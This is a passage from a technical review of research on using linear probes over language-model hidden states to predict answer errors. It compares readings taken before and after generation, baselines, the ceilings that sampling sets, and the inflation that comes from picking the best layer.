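| Explain, new subject areas | 0.686 | 0.619 | 0.067 |

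(For the original Mintaka, the paper prints a difference of 0.085, which doesn't match its own scores. It also gives a second AQE for HotpotQA, 0.701.)

The fall from 0.888 to 0.703 on ParaRel is the best evidence here for the question-reading view, because it requires no subtraction. Much of what the probe had learned applied only to subject areas in its training data.

The differences are harder to interpret. Seo and colleagues conclude that probes use more model-side information once the shortcuts are gone, since the difference grows on three of the four datasets. But AUROCs don't add up like this. If the question-side and model-side signals are independent and follow bell curves, the quantity that adds is z², where z is the point on a standard bell curve with a share of the area below it equal to the AUROC:

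z(total)² = z(question)² + z(model)²

On the original ParaRel, z is 1.21 for LLaMA's states and 0.94 for the AQE. That leaves 0.77 for the model side, which alone would give an AUROC of 0.78. With new subject areas, the same calculation gives 0.69. By this calculation, the model-side signal starts large and shrinks, whereas subtracting AUROCs makes it appear to double from a very small value. The assumptions won't hold exactly, but the calculation shows that an AUROC only 0.06 above a high AQE can reflect a substantial model-side signal.

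The result of the subtraction also depends on the encoder. sBERT may miss features that LLaMA represents, such as how many steps a question takes to answer, and the subtraction would then count them as LLaMA's self-knowledge. sBERT may also detect that a name is famous, which is both a fact about the question and a clue to what LLaMA knows.

In another comparison, Seo and colleagues told the model to answer in one word and averaged the probabilities of its top candidates for the first token. This average is a single number, so it can carry little information about the question's topic. It scored 0.69 on the original ParaRel, compared with 0.89 for the probe, and 0.73 on new subject areas, compared with 0.70 for the probe.

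### Recall without truth

A probe might respond to the model's knowledge and still miss errors, because a model can use what it has learned and still answer wrongly. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 unfinished sentences based on Wikidata. A model with no information about Brenda Johnston may complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland", which is an unassociated hallucination. It may also produce an associated hallucination, such as placing Barack Obama's birth in Chicago because the two names often occur together in its training text.

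To sort the errors, Cheang and colleagues stopped the tokens after the name from attending to it and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities shifted. They counted an error as an associated hallucination if the shift was larger than the average for correct answers. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

They then intervened on the lookup in three ways, layer by layer: corrupting the name's hidden states, cutting the attention from the name to the last token, and corrupting the last token's hidden state. Each intervention had similar effects on correct answers and associated hallucinations, and much weaker effects on unassociated hallucinations. As they acknowledge, the sorting rule already guarantees a strong attention result for associated hallucinations. They treat the other two interventions as independent checks, but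 this slightly overstates their independence, because an answer that depends on the name will tend to change when the name's state does.

For the detection test, they trained separate probes for each kind of error and tested each on 200 errors and 200 correct answers. The hidden states seem to come from the prompt, since they describe the last token as the one from which the model generates its answer. The table gives AUROCs.

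| Predictor | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| State at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probability of the answer token | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Associated hallucinations mostly escape detection. A score of 0.69 is clearly better than chance at this sample size (the standard error without any signal is about 0.03), so the hidden states hold some information about these errors, but too little to detect them reliably. Associated hallucinations made up 16% of LLaMA's errors overall and about 29% of its errors on the subjects with the most page views, which are probably the ones people ask about most.

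Fine-tuning had the same limit. After Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to refuse in unassociated cases, it refused 82% of new unassociated cases and 28% of associated ones. When they trained it on associated cases instead, it refused only 33% of new associated cases.

The page-view row supports the question-reading view, because fame is a property of the question. For unassociated hallucinations, a predictor that uses only the name's fame scores within 0.06 of the best LLaMA probe. The interventions support the opposite view, because they show that the model processes the two kinds of prompt differently. Both views can be true if fame largely determines what a model learned.

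### Stronger baselines

A probe's margin depends on the baseline it is compared with. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) compared probes at the last prompt token, before generation, with the best of four classifiers that use only information about the prompt. The first uses word frequencies. The second uses numerical features such as length and the year mentioned, the third adds the subject area, and the fourth also adds a label for how difficult he expected the question to be.

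The study's 784 questions cover well-known facts, obscure facts, and events after the models' training data ends. If the set had no obscure facts, a probe could predict errors just by recognizing questions about recent events. On Qwen3-1.7B, the probe was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best baseline at predicting whether the model would answer correctly. On the obscure facts alone, it did 2.5 points worse. Both differences are within the variation between test folds, and the probe had the advantage of using the best of 29 layers.

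The same states were much better at separating refusals from confabulations, Kazei's term for confident wrong answers. They beat the best baseline by 7.4 points for Qwen and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B, but by only 2.2 for Llama 3.2 3B, which is within the noise. Kazei explains the contrast by arguing that the state that produces the first word must contain an upcoming refusal, while the model doesn't have to represent whether its answer is correct.

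Kazei also found the best counterexample to the question-reading view. On PopQA and TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions, Llama's probe beat the best prompt baseline by 21 to 25 points, compared with 4.4 points for Qwen on PopQA. About 83% of Llama's margin remained when he excluded refusals. Using a larger Qwen model, with 4 billion parameters, changed Qwen's margin by less than 2 points, so size doesn't explain the gap. Kazei suggests the explanation is Llama 3's training, in which Meta taught the model to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. The published descriptions of Qwen3 and Gemma mention no such stage. If he is right, a model's state may contain a strong signal about correctness when training has given the model a use for it.

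For reasoning tasks, problem difficulty is the harder baseline to beat. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* uses Ouro-RLTT, a model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. On 1,164 synthetic logic questions, a baseline combined the model's confidence in its first 48 reasoning tokens with six facts about the question, including its length and the number of proof steps. This baseline reached an AUROC of 0.681. A probe on the hidden states over the prompt and the same 48 tokens reached 0.683, and combining the two raised the AUROC to 0.734. The 95% interval for that gain runs from −0.006 to 0.109, so the true gain might be zero.

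These states include generated reasoning. When only the state at the last prompt token, before any reasoning, was added to the baseline, the baseline's score rose only from 0.681 to 0.709, so on this task the prompt state predicts little beyond difficulty.

The model's output probabilities are another low-compute alternative to the probe. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, added irrelevant details to physics problems, such as the floor area of the laboratory in a question about kinetic energy. Changing the area from 10 to 80 m² cut the probability that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave to the correct answer by a factor of about 2.8. They called a problem sensitive if such a change lowered the probability by a factor of at least 1.65. Their probe at the last prompt token predicted this sensitivity, which differs from predicting errors because the model can be sensitive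 and still answer correctly.

The probe scored 0.760 on 135 problems, and a classifier using the words of the prompt scored 0.651. Mishra and colleagues also trained a classifier on the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which measures how widely they are spread:

entropy = −Σ p · log(p)

Entropy alone reached 0.727. The probe reached 0.760 at the best of 28 layers, and its lead of 0.033 has an interval from −0.074 to 0.141. The word classifier was weaker than the probe, which suggests that the probe uses more than the question. The near-tie with entropy doesn't contradict this, because entropy also comes from the model. But if output probabilities predict errors as well as hidden states do, using hidden states may not be worth the extra work.

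### Prompts that contain the answer

Some benchmarks make detection even easier. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) examined six datasets used to test hallucination detectors and found that four put both a correct and a hallucinated answer in the prompt. On one of these four, HaluEval, a baseline that only compares the wording of the hallucinated answer with that of the reference answer reached an AUROC of 0.98.

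Their own supervised probe scored 0.96 on HaluEval, but 0.62 when they had the model write its answers freely instead. They read the states over the tokens of the response, so this is evidence about detection after the answer. But a pre-generation probe would have the same problem on these datasets, because the leaked text is in the prompt.

Leakage doesn't account for every good result. On HaluBench, which has no answers in the prompt, two supervised probes reached 0.91, while the wording baseline reached 0.77. Hussain and Kantarcioglu state that all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, a dataset of answers based on retrieved documents, but their results table lists one method at 0.78 and another at 0.39. Their rerun on HaluEval is therefore more reliable than their overall verdict on the field.

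### Two answers to the same question

Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question would control for every question feature, but it can't test a pre-generation probe. The prompt's hidden states are the same for both answers, so the probe gives them the same score, and its AUROC within a question is exactly 0.5 however good it is.

Even a probe that knows each question's exact risk of error can have a limited AUROC. If the model has a 70% chance of error on half the questions and a 30% chance on the other half, such a probe has an AUROC of 0.70, by the same formula as for two datasets. An operator therefore can't tell from the AUROC alone whether the probe has found the true risk of every question or has only recognized where the questions came from.

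Once the model has started to reason, the probe can be tested on right and wrong answers to the same question. The looped-model study did this with pairs of answers to logic questions. Using the states over the prompt and the first 48 reasoning tokens, the probe gave the right answer the better score in 74% of 73 held-out pairs. Token confidence and question features scored 52%. Question difficulty can't explain this result, but the visible text can, since a word-frequency classifier given the same tokens was right for 75%. In a larger set of pairs, the probe's success came almost entirely from cases where the wrong answer would state its conclusion sooner, so the probe may have detected how soon the conclusion would come.

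### Predicting one model's errors from another's state

For pre-generation probes, the alternative is to keep the questions fixed and change the model. Take two models, A and B. Train one probe on A's states and another on B's, both to predict A's errors, and compare:

self-advantage = AUROC(A's states, A's errors) − AUROC(B's states, A's errors)

Model A's hidden states should predict A's errors better than model B's states do if the probe reads what A in particular knows, and about as well if it reads only the question. The test should also be run with the models swapped, because B might be a stronger model with richer states.

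In an early test, Ji and colleagues found that Mistral's hidden states predicted Llama2's errors almost as well as Llama2's own. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) makes a fuller comparison by adding probes on a separate text-embedding model. On full test sets of factual questions, a model's own states had only a small advantage over the embeddings, and for two of three models they did about as well as another model's states. On mathematics they had no advantage over either. The paper calls this an initial finding, and it concerns correctness probes in general, not specifically those applied before generation.

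Three studies with other methods also found little sign of self-knowledge.

- *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) fine-tuned models from five families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, to predict whether a given model would be correct. Models had no consistent advantage in predicting their own results, even when they saw only the question. Fine-tuning changes the model, so this isn't a test of a probe on fixed states.
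- *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) reports that Mistral models were often better than LLaMA models at judging LLaMA's own answers. This appears to be a judgment of finished answers.
- *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) used stated confidence. The average yes-or-no confidence of 20 models predicted a model's correctness better than 20 samples of that model's own confidence, in all but one case, which was nearly a tie.

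Full test sets can only roughly distinguish a probe that reads the question from one that reads the model's knowledge, because different models tend to fail on the same questions.

| | B wrong | B right |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong | 40 | 10 |
| A right | 10 | 40 |

The two views make different predictions on the questions where A and B disagree. A classifier that flags exactly the questions B gets wrong uses no information specific to A, yet it predicts A's errors with an AUROC of 0.80. On the 20 questions where the models disagree, it ranks every pair the wrong way round and scores an AUROC of 0. A probe with access to A's own knowledge would do well on those 20, but they are only a fifth of the test, so its advantage on the full set could look small.

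Gottesman and Geva avoided this problem by fine-tuning a single model to change what it knew. The resulting rise in KEEN scores shows that hidden states can carry knowledge specific to a model. The cross-model results suggest that such knowledge adds little to the average score on common benchmarks.

### Difficulty as a useful warning

An operator might reply that a warning that a question is hard for this model is useful whatever the probe picked up. In the example with two datasets, a system that abstains on every question from A avoids 80 errors and loses 20 correct answers, and the error rate among the answers it gives falls from 50% to 20%. The probe has also learned something about this model, because the error labels came from the model's own answers, and another model might make more errors on B than on A.

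The reply is sound as long as users' questions resemble the training questions. If users ask only the kind of question found in A, the same probe flags everything or nothing. The probe also fails on exceptions within a topic. Seo and colleagues imagine a model that is weak on history but knows a good deal about Abraham Lincoln. A probe that goes by topic would withhold its answers about Lincoln, even though they can be trusted.

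If the probe's score comes from topic and question type, a text classifier trained on the same error labels can give the same warning without access to the model's internals. The looped-model study did find a benefit from hidden states over surface features, with abstention raising accuracy on the accepted answers by 4.2 points when the system answered 70% of the questions. But that probe read outputs the system had already generated. For a warning before generation, Mishra and colleagues recommend comparing the probe with the simplest trained baseline that could explain its score, on the same resampled questions. An operator who runs that comparison on questions from actual use will learn whether the hidden states add anything there.

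## The view that most of the signal appears only as the answer is written

When a model finishes reading a prompt, whether it will answer correctly is still partly undecided. If it samples, one unlikely token early in the answer can lead to a mistake later in the sentence. Wording matters even without sampling. For example, "He was born in" can continue with a place or a year, and the model may be able to give only one of them correctly. On a problem with several steps, the model writes intermediate results and uses them in later steps, so an error in the third line arises only as that line is written. A probe on the finished answer has access to all of these events, which a probe on the prompt would have to predict.

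### The ceiling that sampling sets

The best possible early warning is a probe that outputs each question's exact chance of error. If half the questions have a 30% chance of error and half a 70% chance, even this probe reaches an AUROC of only 0.70 on single sampled answers. More training data or a better layer can't raise that score, because the probe's output already captures everything about the outcome that the prompt determines.

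A similar ceiling exists for any mix of questions. Draw two questions at random, with error risks p and q, where p is the larger. The riskier question alone produces an error with probability p(1 − q), and the probe ranks that pair correctly. The safer question alone produces one with probability q(1 − p), and the probe ranks that pair wrongly. The difference between the two is p − q. If m is the average risk, a pair with exactly one error arises with probability 2m(1 − m). AUROC is 0.5 plus half the excess of correct over wrong rankings among such pairs, which gives:

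ceiling = 0.5 + (average of |p − q|) / (4 · m · (1 − m))

In the example, p and q differ by 0.4 in half of all pairs and are equal in the rest, so the average difference is 0.2. With m = 0.5, the ceiling is 0.70.

| Error risks | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|
| 20% for every question | 0.50 |
| 30% for half, 70% for half | 0.70 |
| Spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 0.83 |
| 10% for half, 90% for half | 0.90 |
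| 0% or 100% for every question | 1.00 |

The last row describes greedy decoding, where the prompt determines the answer, so the ceiling disappears. Miftakhova and Zaytsev's objection that right-or-wrong labels are ill-posed before generation no longer applies either. Most studies that compare early and late readings graded greedy answers, so chance can't explain the gaps they found. Early prediction is hard in that setting because a linear probe on the prompt has to predict the result of computation that the model will do over many further tokens.

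How much sampling matters also depends on the model. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, asked three models questions about company filings, then sampled eight more answers to each question. All eight matched the greedy answer on 82% of questions for Qwen3-8B, but on only 36% for Llama-3.1-8B. For many answers sampled from the Llama model, the hidden states at the prompt therefore cannot determine the outcome.

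### Predicting uncertainty instead of errors

A probe can avoid the ceiling by predicting something that the prompt does determine, such as how widely the model's answers vary. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, sampled ten answers per question and grouped those with the same meaning. With p(C) as the share of answers in group C:

semantic entropy = −Σ p(C) · log p(C)

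If seven of ten answers mean "Paris", two "Lyon" and one "Rome", the semantic entropy is 0.80. It ranges from 0, when all ten answers have the same meaning, to 2.30, when each has a different meaning. Kossen and colleagues divided the questions into high-entropy and low-entropy groups and trained linear probes to predict a question's group from a single hidden state.

These probes scored between 0.7 and 0.95 AUROC at the last token of the finished answer, depending on the model and dataset, and only slightly lower at the last prompt token. This is good evidence that a model's uncertainty is largely readable before it writes the answer. Kossen and colleagues caution, however, that the medical dataset BioASQ contains many yes-or-no questions. These allow few different answers, so a probe can predict low entropy there by recognizing the question type.

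A separate test suggests that the probes do more than that. When Kossen and colleagues added a helpful passage to trivia questions, Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although it was trained without such passages. The hidden states in this test were taken after the answer.

However, an answer with low semantic entropy can still be wrong. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its semantic entropy is 0, and a perfect semantic entropy probe would classify that answer as safe.

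### Before and after, on the same answers

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (preprint October 2024, ICLR 2025), Orgad, Toker and colleagues made the most influential case for reading hidden states as the answer is written. Earlier studies had usually probed the last token of an answer, but a long answer may end far from the words that matter. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right. Orgad and colleagues call such words the exact answer tokens and used a language model to find them.

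They trained linear probes at every layer and token. The signal was strong at the end of the prompt, weakened as the model began to write, and peaked at the exact answer. They interpret the early signal as information about the model's general ability to answer the question.

Two 2026 studies compare early and late readings on questions about a text in the prompt. In *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, Singh used short passages in English, Hindi and synthetic Hinglish, a mixture of the two, and took the late reading at the last answer token. Wang used two sets of questions about financial reports, FinQA and TAT-QA, and the models reasoned step by step before giving a number. His late reading averages the states of all generated tokens, including the reasoning. The table shows the range of AUROCs across the two or three models in each study.

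| Task | Last prompt token | Late reading | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.76–0.77 | 0.83–0.85 | 0.06–0.09 |
| Pronouns and gender stereotypes (Winobias) | 0.80–0.82 | 0.92–0.93 | 0.10–0.13 |
| Mathematics (Math) | 0.72 | 0.92–0.95 | 0.20–0.23 |
| Questions on English passages | 0.76–0.77 | 0.81–0.89 | 0.04–0.14 |
| Financial reports (FinQA) | 0.68–0.72 | 0.76–0.79 | 0.06–0.08 |
| Financial tables (TAT-QA) | 0.65–0.66 | 0.73–0.75 | 0.07–0.10 |

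The late probe predicts errors better than the early probe for every model and task here. But the early probe is well above chance throughout, so "most of the signal" is an overstatement, except perhaps for mathematics.

The choice of late token also matters, because reading at the wrong one can give worse results than reading before the answer. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the trivia probe of Orgad and colleagues scored 0.76 before the answer but 0.71 at the last generated token. Wang's comparison has a related weakness, because it changes both when the states are read and how many tokens are used. An average over many tokens may be less noisy than a single state, whatever the tokens contain.

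For Hindi and Hinglish, Singh found much higher scores, 0.89 to 0.97 before the answer and 0.95 to 0.99 after it. These scores deserve little weight. Mistral answered 61% of the English questions correctly but only 17 of the 2,242 Hindi ones. The grading rule counts words shared with a reference answer, so a correct reply in English to a Hindi question would probably fail. If that happened often, the probes may have detected the language or form of the reply.

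### What the answer adds

The best evidence that the signal appears late is that a probe can pick out correct answers from several answers to the same question. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and chose the one that their exact-answer probe rated most likely to be right. This improved Mistral-7B-Instruct's accuracy on all three tasks, in some categories by 30 to 40 percentage points. The largest gains came where the model showed no preference for the correct answer. Because all 30 answers share one question, its difficulty and topic can't explain the choice, and a probe applied before generation couldn't choose among them.

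In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) followed up by testing where this late signal comes from in 12 models. They blocked attention from the key words of the question to all later tokens and checked whether the probe's prediction about the answer changed. It changed for some answers but not for others. The predictions that didn't change also remained largely stable when the researchers removed the question and ran the model on the answer alone. Predictions that depended on the question were more common for well-known subjects, while those that didn't were more common for obscure ones.

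Evidence in the answer can't exist before the answer does, which supports the late view. But it may not be new information, since Cheang and colleagues could also predict most errors on obscure names from the prompt. A probe that needs only the answer may also be responding only to how plausible the text looks. Wang trained his probe on an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights and still got an AUROC of 0.625 in a pilot with 800 questions. Surface features of the text alone can produce such a score, so he suggests comparing his results with 0.63 instead of 0.5.

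### A near-chance score from a different kind of test

*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) probes a model that reads a retrieved text, a question and a finished response from another model. The probe predicts whether the response contains unsupported claims. Its AUROC is 0.522 to 0.524 at the last prompt token, compared with 0.733 to 0.803 for an average over the response. Because the probed model did not write the responses, the low AUROC at the last prompt token does not refute early warning, although it appears to.

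The last prompt token comes before the response, so its state holds no information about the response or which model wrote it. The RAGTruth dataset pairs each retrieved text with responses from six models, whose rates of unsupported content range from 9% to 56%. All six responses share the same prompt state, so the probe must give them the same score. Rathmayr and colleagues call the near-chance result expected for this reason. Early warning requires a model's own state to predict its own errors, which their experiment doesn't test.

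The score of 0.52 is surprisingly low even for this setup. In the test set, the share of responses with unsupported claims ranges from 17.8% to 64.3% across three equally large task types. By the ceiling formula, a probe that recognized only the task would score about 0.73 there. The 0.52 was measured on 5,000 training responses instead, and would make more sense if most of them belonged to one task.

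In the paper's main result, observer probes reading complete responses reached 0.879 to 0.894 on the test set. A model can therefore detect many errors in text it didn't write. This suggests that much of the late signal concerns the answer and the documents, rather than information available only to the model that wrote the answer.

### Position zero

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) report the opposite pattern in some larger models, where the signal is strongest before the answer starts. They tested seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters on 500 TriviaQA questions and trained linear probes at five positions. They define position 0 as the state at the last prompt token, before the model has produced any answer token. Position 4 is the state after four answer tokens.

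The table covers the five models with at least 410 million parameters. Output confidence is the probability the model assigned to its answer, adjusted for length.

| Model | Position 0 | Position 4 | Best probe, any position | Output confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.631 | 0.647 | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 0.658 | 0.592 | 0.705 | 0.730 |
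| Pythia-6.9B | 0.603 | 0.604 | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.630 | 0.601 | 0.671 | 0.752 |

The evidence for an early peak is weak. The drop from position 0 to position 4 has a p-value of 0.012 for Pythia-1.4B and 0.038 for Qwen2.5-7B. Roy and colleagues state that the Pythia result remains significant after a Holm-Bonferroni correction for seven tests, but that would require a p-value below about 0.007 (0.05 / 7). The best probe scores higher than position 0 in every row, so either the two columns use different layers or the peak lies between positions 0 and 4.

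A drop by position 4 would also be consistent with what Orgad and colleagues found. In their data, the signal fades after the prompt and returns at the exact answer, which a fixed position a few tokens into the response may miss. Position zero can therefore predict errors better than position 4 but worse than a well-chosen later token.

Output confidence beats the best probe for all five models, by 0.02 to 0.10. (For the two largest models, the gaps are 0.157 and 0.087 in the paper's introduction but 0.101 and 0.081 in its results table.) Output confidence beats position 0 alone by 0.07 to 0.16. So on short trivia answers, an operator who can wait for the answer gets a better detector without training anything.

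That doesn't hold for long calculations. On FinQA, Wang's pre-generation probe scored 0.72 for both Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, while the best measure based on token probabilities scored 0.61 and 0.65, respectively. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe scored lower, at 0.68 against 0.71. Token probabilities may work less well on long calculations because many of them reflect the choice of words more than the result.

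Roy and colleagues argue that output-based methods can't give a warning before generation, which is true of their own confidence measure because it needs the whole answer. But the model computes the probabilities for its first answer token from the last prompt token's state, so they are available as early as the probe's input. The entropy baseline of Mishra and colleagues, which nearly matched their probe, used such probabilities.

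The "correction" in the title refers to a second experiment, in which Roy and colleagues added the probe's direction to the state at position zero, at six strengths. No wrong answer became right in any model. They conclude that the direction may accompany errors without causing them. Another explanation is that a model without the relevant fact can't produce it however its state changes, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether the early signal reflects missing knowledge.

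### Tasks that widen or narrow the gap

In Orgad and colleagues' results, the gap between early and late readings is smallest on trivia and largest on mathematics. This fits the lookup account, in which a model retrieves a fact while it reads the question but works out a calculation while it writes. However, Wang's gap on FinQA, which also requires calculation, is only 0.06 to 0.08. Part of the difference probably comes from how the late reading is taken, since Wang averages over the whole response and Orgad and colleagues use the answer itself. When Orgad and colleagues use the last generated token instead, their mathematics gap shrinks to 0.02 for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 0.10 for Llama 3 8B Instruct.

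The gap also depends on whether the model would give the same answer again. Wang calls an answer confident if all eight resamples agree with it, and unsure otherwise. The table gives AUROCs on FinQA.

| Model | Confident, before | Confident, after | Unsure, before | Unsure, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.727 | 0.766 | 0.620 | 0.722 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.699 | 0.701 | 0.640 | 0.730 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.715 | 0.755 | 0.626 | 0.715 |

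The gap is at most 0.04 for confident answers and about 0.09 to 0.10 for unsure ones. This pattern makes sense even though Wang graded greedy answers. When several answers are almost equally probable, small differences during generation determine which one the model writes, and these are hard to predict from the prompt state. TAT-QA doesn't show the same pattern, but its confident groups contain only 44 to 74 wrong answers per model.

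Errors that a model repeats are hard to identify even from hidden states in the answer. In another test on TriviaQA, Orgad and colleagues used these states to predict how a model's 30 sampled answers to a question would vary. Their probes scored 0.84 to 0.90 at recognizing questions that drew more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for those where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time.

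Waiting for the answer helps little with the repeated errors in FinQA. Wang simulated a reviewer who checks the riskiest 20% of answers and counted the confident errors the reviewer would catch.

| Model | Pre-generation probe | Late probe | Combined output signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38% | 40% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30% | 26% | 11% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 34% | 33% | 22% |

The output signals combine token probabilities with the model's true-or-false judgment of its answer. They miss most of these errors because the model assigns them as much confidence as its correct answers. The pre-generation probe catches about as many of these errors as the late probe.

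## Which layer to read

A model with 32 layers computes 32 successive hidden states for the last prompt token, and researchers can train a probe on any of them. Some layers contain more usable information about an upcoming error than others. But a researcher who tries every layer and reports the best one will overstate how well the probe works.

### What changes with depth

The usual account divides a network into three stages. Early layers represent which tokens are present and how neighboring tokens form names and phrases. Middle layers gather facts about the subject. The last layers use the result to predict the next token.

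The middle stage has the best evidence, because Ferrando and colleagues traced how attention heads collect a name and then extract its attributes. Their work covers short factual prompts, so it gives limited support for claims about word problems or code. The evidence for the last stage comes from layer-by-layer predictions by Lombardo and colleagues. These also show that the stages overlap, since the token the model finally chooses sometimes ranks first long before the last layers.

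Some chat models use a template that ends every prompt with the same token. The starting vector at that position is then the same for every question, unless the model adds position information to it, and a probe on that vector would score exactly 0.5. Information about the question reaches that position later, through attention, so the first few layers are unlikely to be the best place to read the last prompt token.

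*DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) argues that the last layers discard confidence information because next-token prediction doesn't require it, but this is doubtful. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so information stays there unless a later layer cancels it, although it may become harder to extract with a small classifier. Next-token prediction also requires something like confidence, which determines how widely the model spreads its probabilities.

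### Layer curves before and after the answer

DRIFT, first released as HALT, reads the states of all question tokens at one layer, so it can run before the model answers. Its classifier is a small transformer rather than a linear probe. With question tokens alone, it scored 0.71 to 0.87 AUROC across three models and four question sets, each time at the best-performing layer.

Bhatnagar and colleagues also plotted the score at every layer on WebQuestions, a set of factual questions. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it rose unevenly to a peak of 0.877 around layer 20 of 28, then declined. In their main results for the same model and dataset, the score is 0.840 with question tokens alone and 0.877 with answer tokens added. Since the peak matches the score with answer tokens, the curve probably doesn't show how well each layer predicts errors before the answer.

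Two other studies read states after an answer the model did not write. The benchmark supplies a true and a false answer, the model reads one of them after the prompt, and the probe uses the state at the last token. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, did this with three chat models with weights compressed to 4 bits, using 400 items from each of four datasets. The probes' scores rose through the early layers, leveled off, and fell slightly near the output.

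The curve for Llama-3.1-8B on HaluEval was flat at about 0.998 from layer 12 to layer 24. That plateau is weak evidence about where a model represents truth, because Hussain and Kantarcioglu nearly solved HaluEval by comparing wording alone.

In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) used base models from the same three families. Like Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, they computed the difference between the average states of the two classes. Projecting each state onto that direction gave an AUROC of 0.834, and removing the direction left an AUROC of 0.499. A logistic regression on the full state reached 0.952 at the best layer (14 for Llama, 16 for Mistral and 18 for Qwen).

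These layers may not be the best ones for a model's own errors. In a pilot with 817 examples, Lee and colleagues learned the direction from supplied answers and tested it on answers Qwen wrote itself, where the AUROC was 0.477, about chance. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) used the models' own answers and combined the states of all generated tokens. Its scores peaked at around 40–45% of the models' depth.

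The claim that the signal rises steadily comes from Blashchuk (2026), *Hidden State Geometry Predicts Hallucination Before Generation*, a replication package on the data repository Zenodo. The package's description gives results for linear probes on hidden states computed before the first answer token. Their AUROC rose from 0.628 at layer 0 to 0.757 at layer 26 of a 32-layer model, apparently Llama 3.1 8B.

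| Study | State | Model | Best layer | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blashchuk | before the answer | Llama 3.1 8B (apparently) | 26 of 32 | 81% |
| Bhatnagar and colleagues | probably after | LLaMA-2-7B | about 14 of 32 | 44% |
| | | Qwen2.5-7B | about 20 of 28 | 71% |
| | | Gemma-3-4B | about 28 of 35 | 80% |
| Aiersilan (three natural-language datasets) | after a supplied answer | Llama-3.1-8B | 13–17 of 32 | 41–53% |
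| | | Mistral-7B | 14–18 of 32 | 44–56% |
| | | Qwen2.5-7B | 19–25 of 28 | 68–89% |
| Lee and colleagues | after a supplied answer | Llama-3.1-8B | 14 of 32 | 44% |
| | | Mistral-7B | 16 of 32 | 50% |
| | | Qwen2.5-7B | 18 of 28 | 64% |
| Fujikawa and Sato | after the model's own answer | three models, 8 to 70 billion parameters | not a single layer | 40–45% |

Qwen2.5-7B peaks at a later layer than the Llama and Mistral models in every study that includes it, so the advice to read the middle layer doesn't hold for all models. Only one entry in the table is clearly pre-generation, and it is weak.

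Blashchuk's stored data contain 283 examples. If about half were errors, the standard error without any signal would be about 0.034, while the average rise per layer was 0.005. The overall increase may well be real, but the sample is too small to show that every layer adds something.

The score of 0.628 at layer 0 also needs an explanation. If layer 0 is the starting vector of a final token that is the same in every prompt, the score should be 0.5. The result would make sense if the prompts ended in different tokens, if the probe combined several tokens, or if "layer 0" meant the output of the first layer.

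The curve that peaks at layer 26 of 32 rises and then falls like the others, but its peak is later than the other peaks for Llama models. The lookup account may explain this, because before the answer, a probe can find the retrieved facts at the last prompt token only after later attention heads have moved them there.

### How picking the best layer creates a signal

Suppose the hidden states contain nothing about errors, and the test set has 100 errors and 100 correct answers. Each layer's AUROC then varies around 0.5 with a standard error of 0.041. If 32 layers gave independent scores, the best of them would be expected to lie about 2.07 standard errors above the average:

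expected best score = 0.5 + 2.07 × 0.041 ≈ 0.58

A single useless probe scores above 0.58 on about 2.5% of tests. Across 32 independent probes, one per layer, the chance that at least one scores above 0.58 is 1 − 0.975³², or about 56%. A researcher who reports only the highest-scoring layer would therefore have an apparently significant result more often than not.

Real layers are not independent, because each one adds to the state it receives. If the chance errors of any two layers have a correlation ρ, part of the error is common to all layers and moves every score up or down together. Picking the best layer can exploit only the rest:

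expected best score ≈ 0.5 + 2.07 · SE · √(1 − ρ)

| Correlation ρ | 100 errors, 100 correct | 1,000 errors, 1,000 correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

Correlation between layers reduces the inflation but removes it only if all layers make exactly the same errors. More data also reduces it, while each additional choice increases it. For example, trying four pooling rules at each of 32 layers gives 128 candidates, and the best of 128 independent probes with no predictive power would score about 0.61 on the smaller test set.

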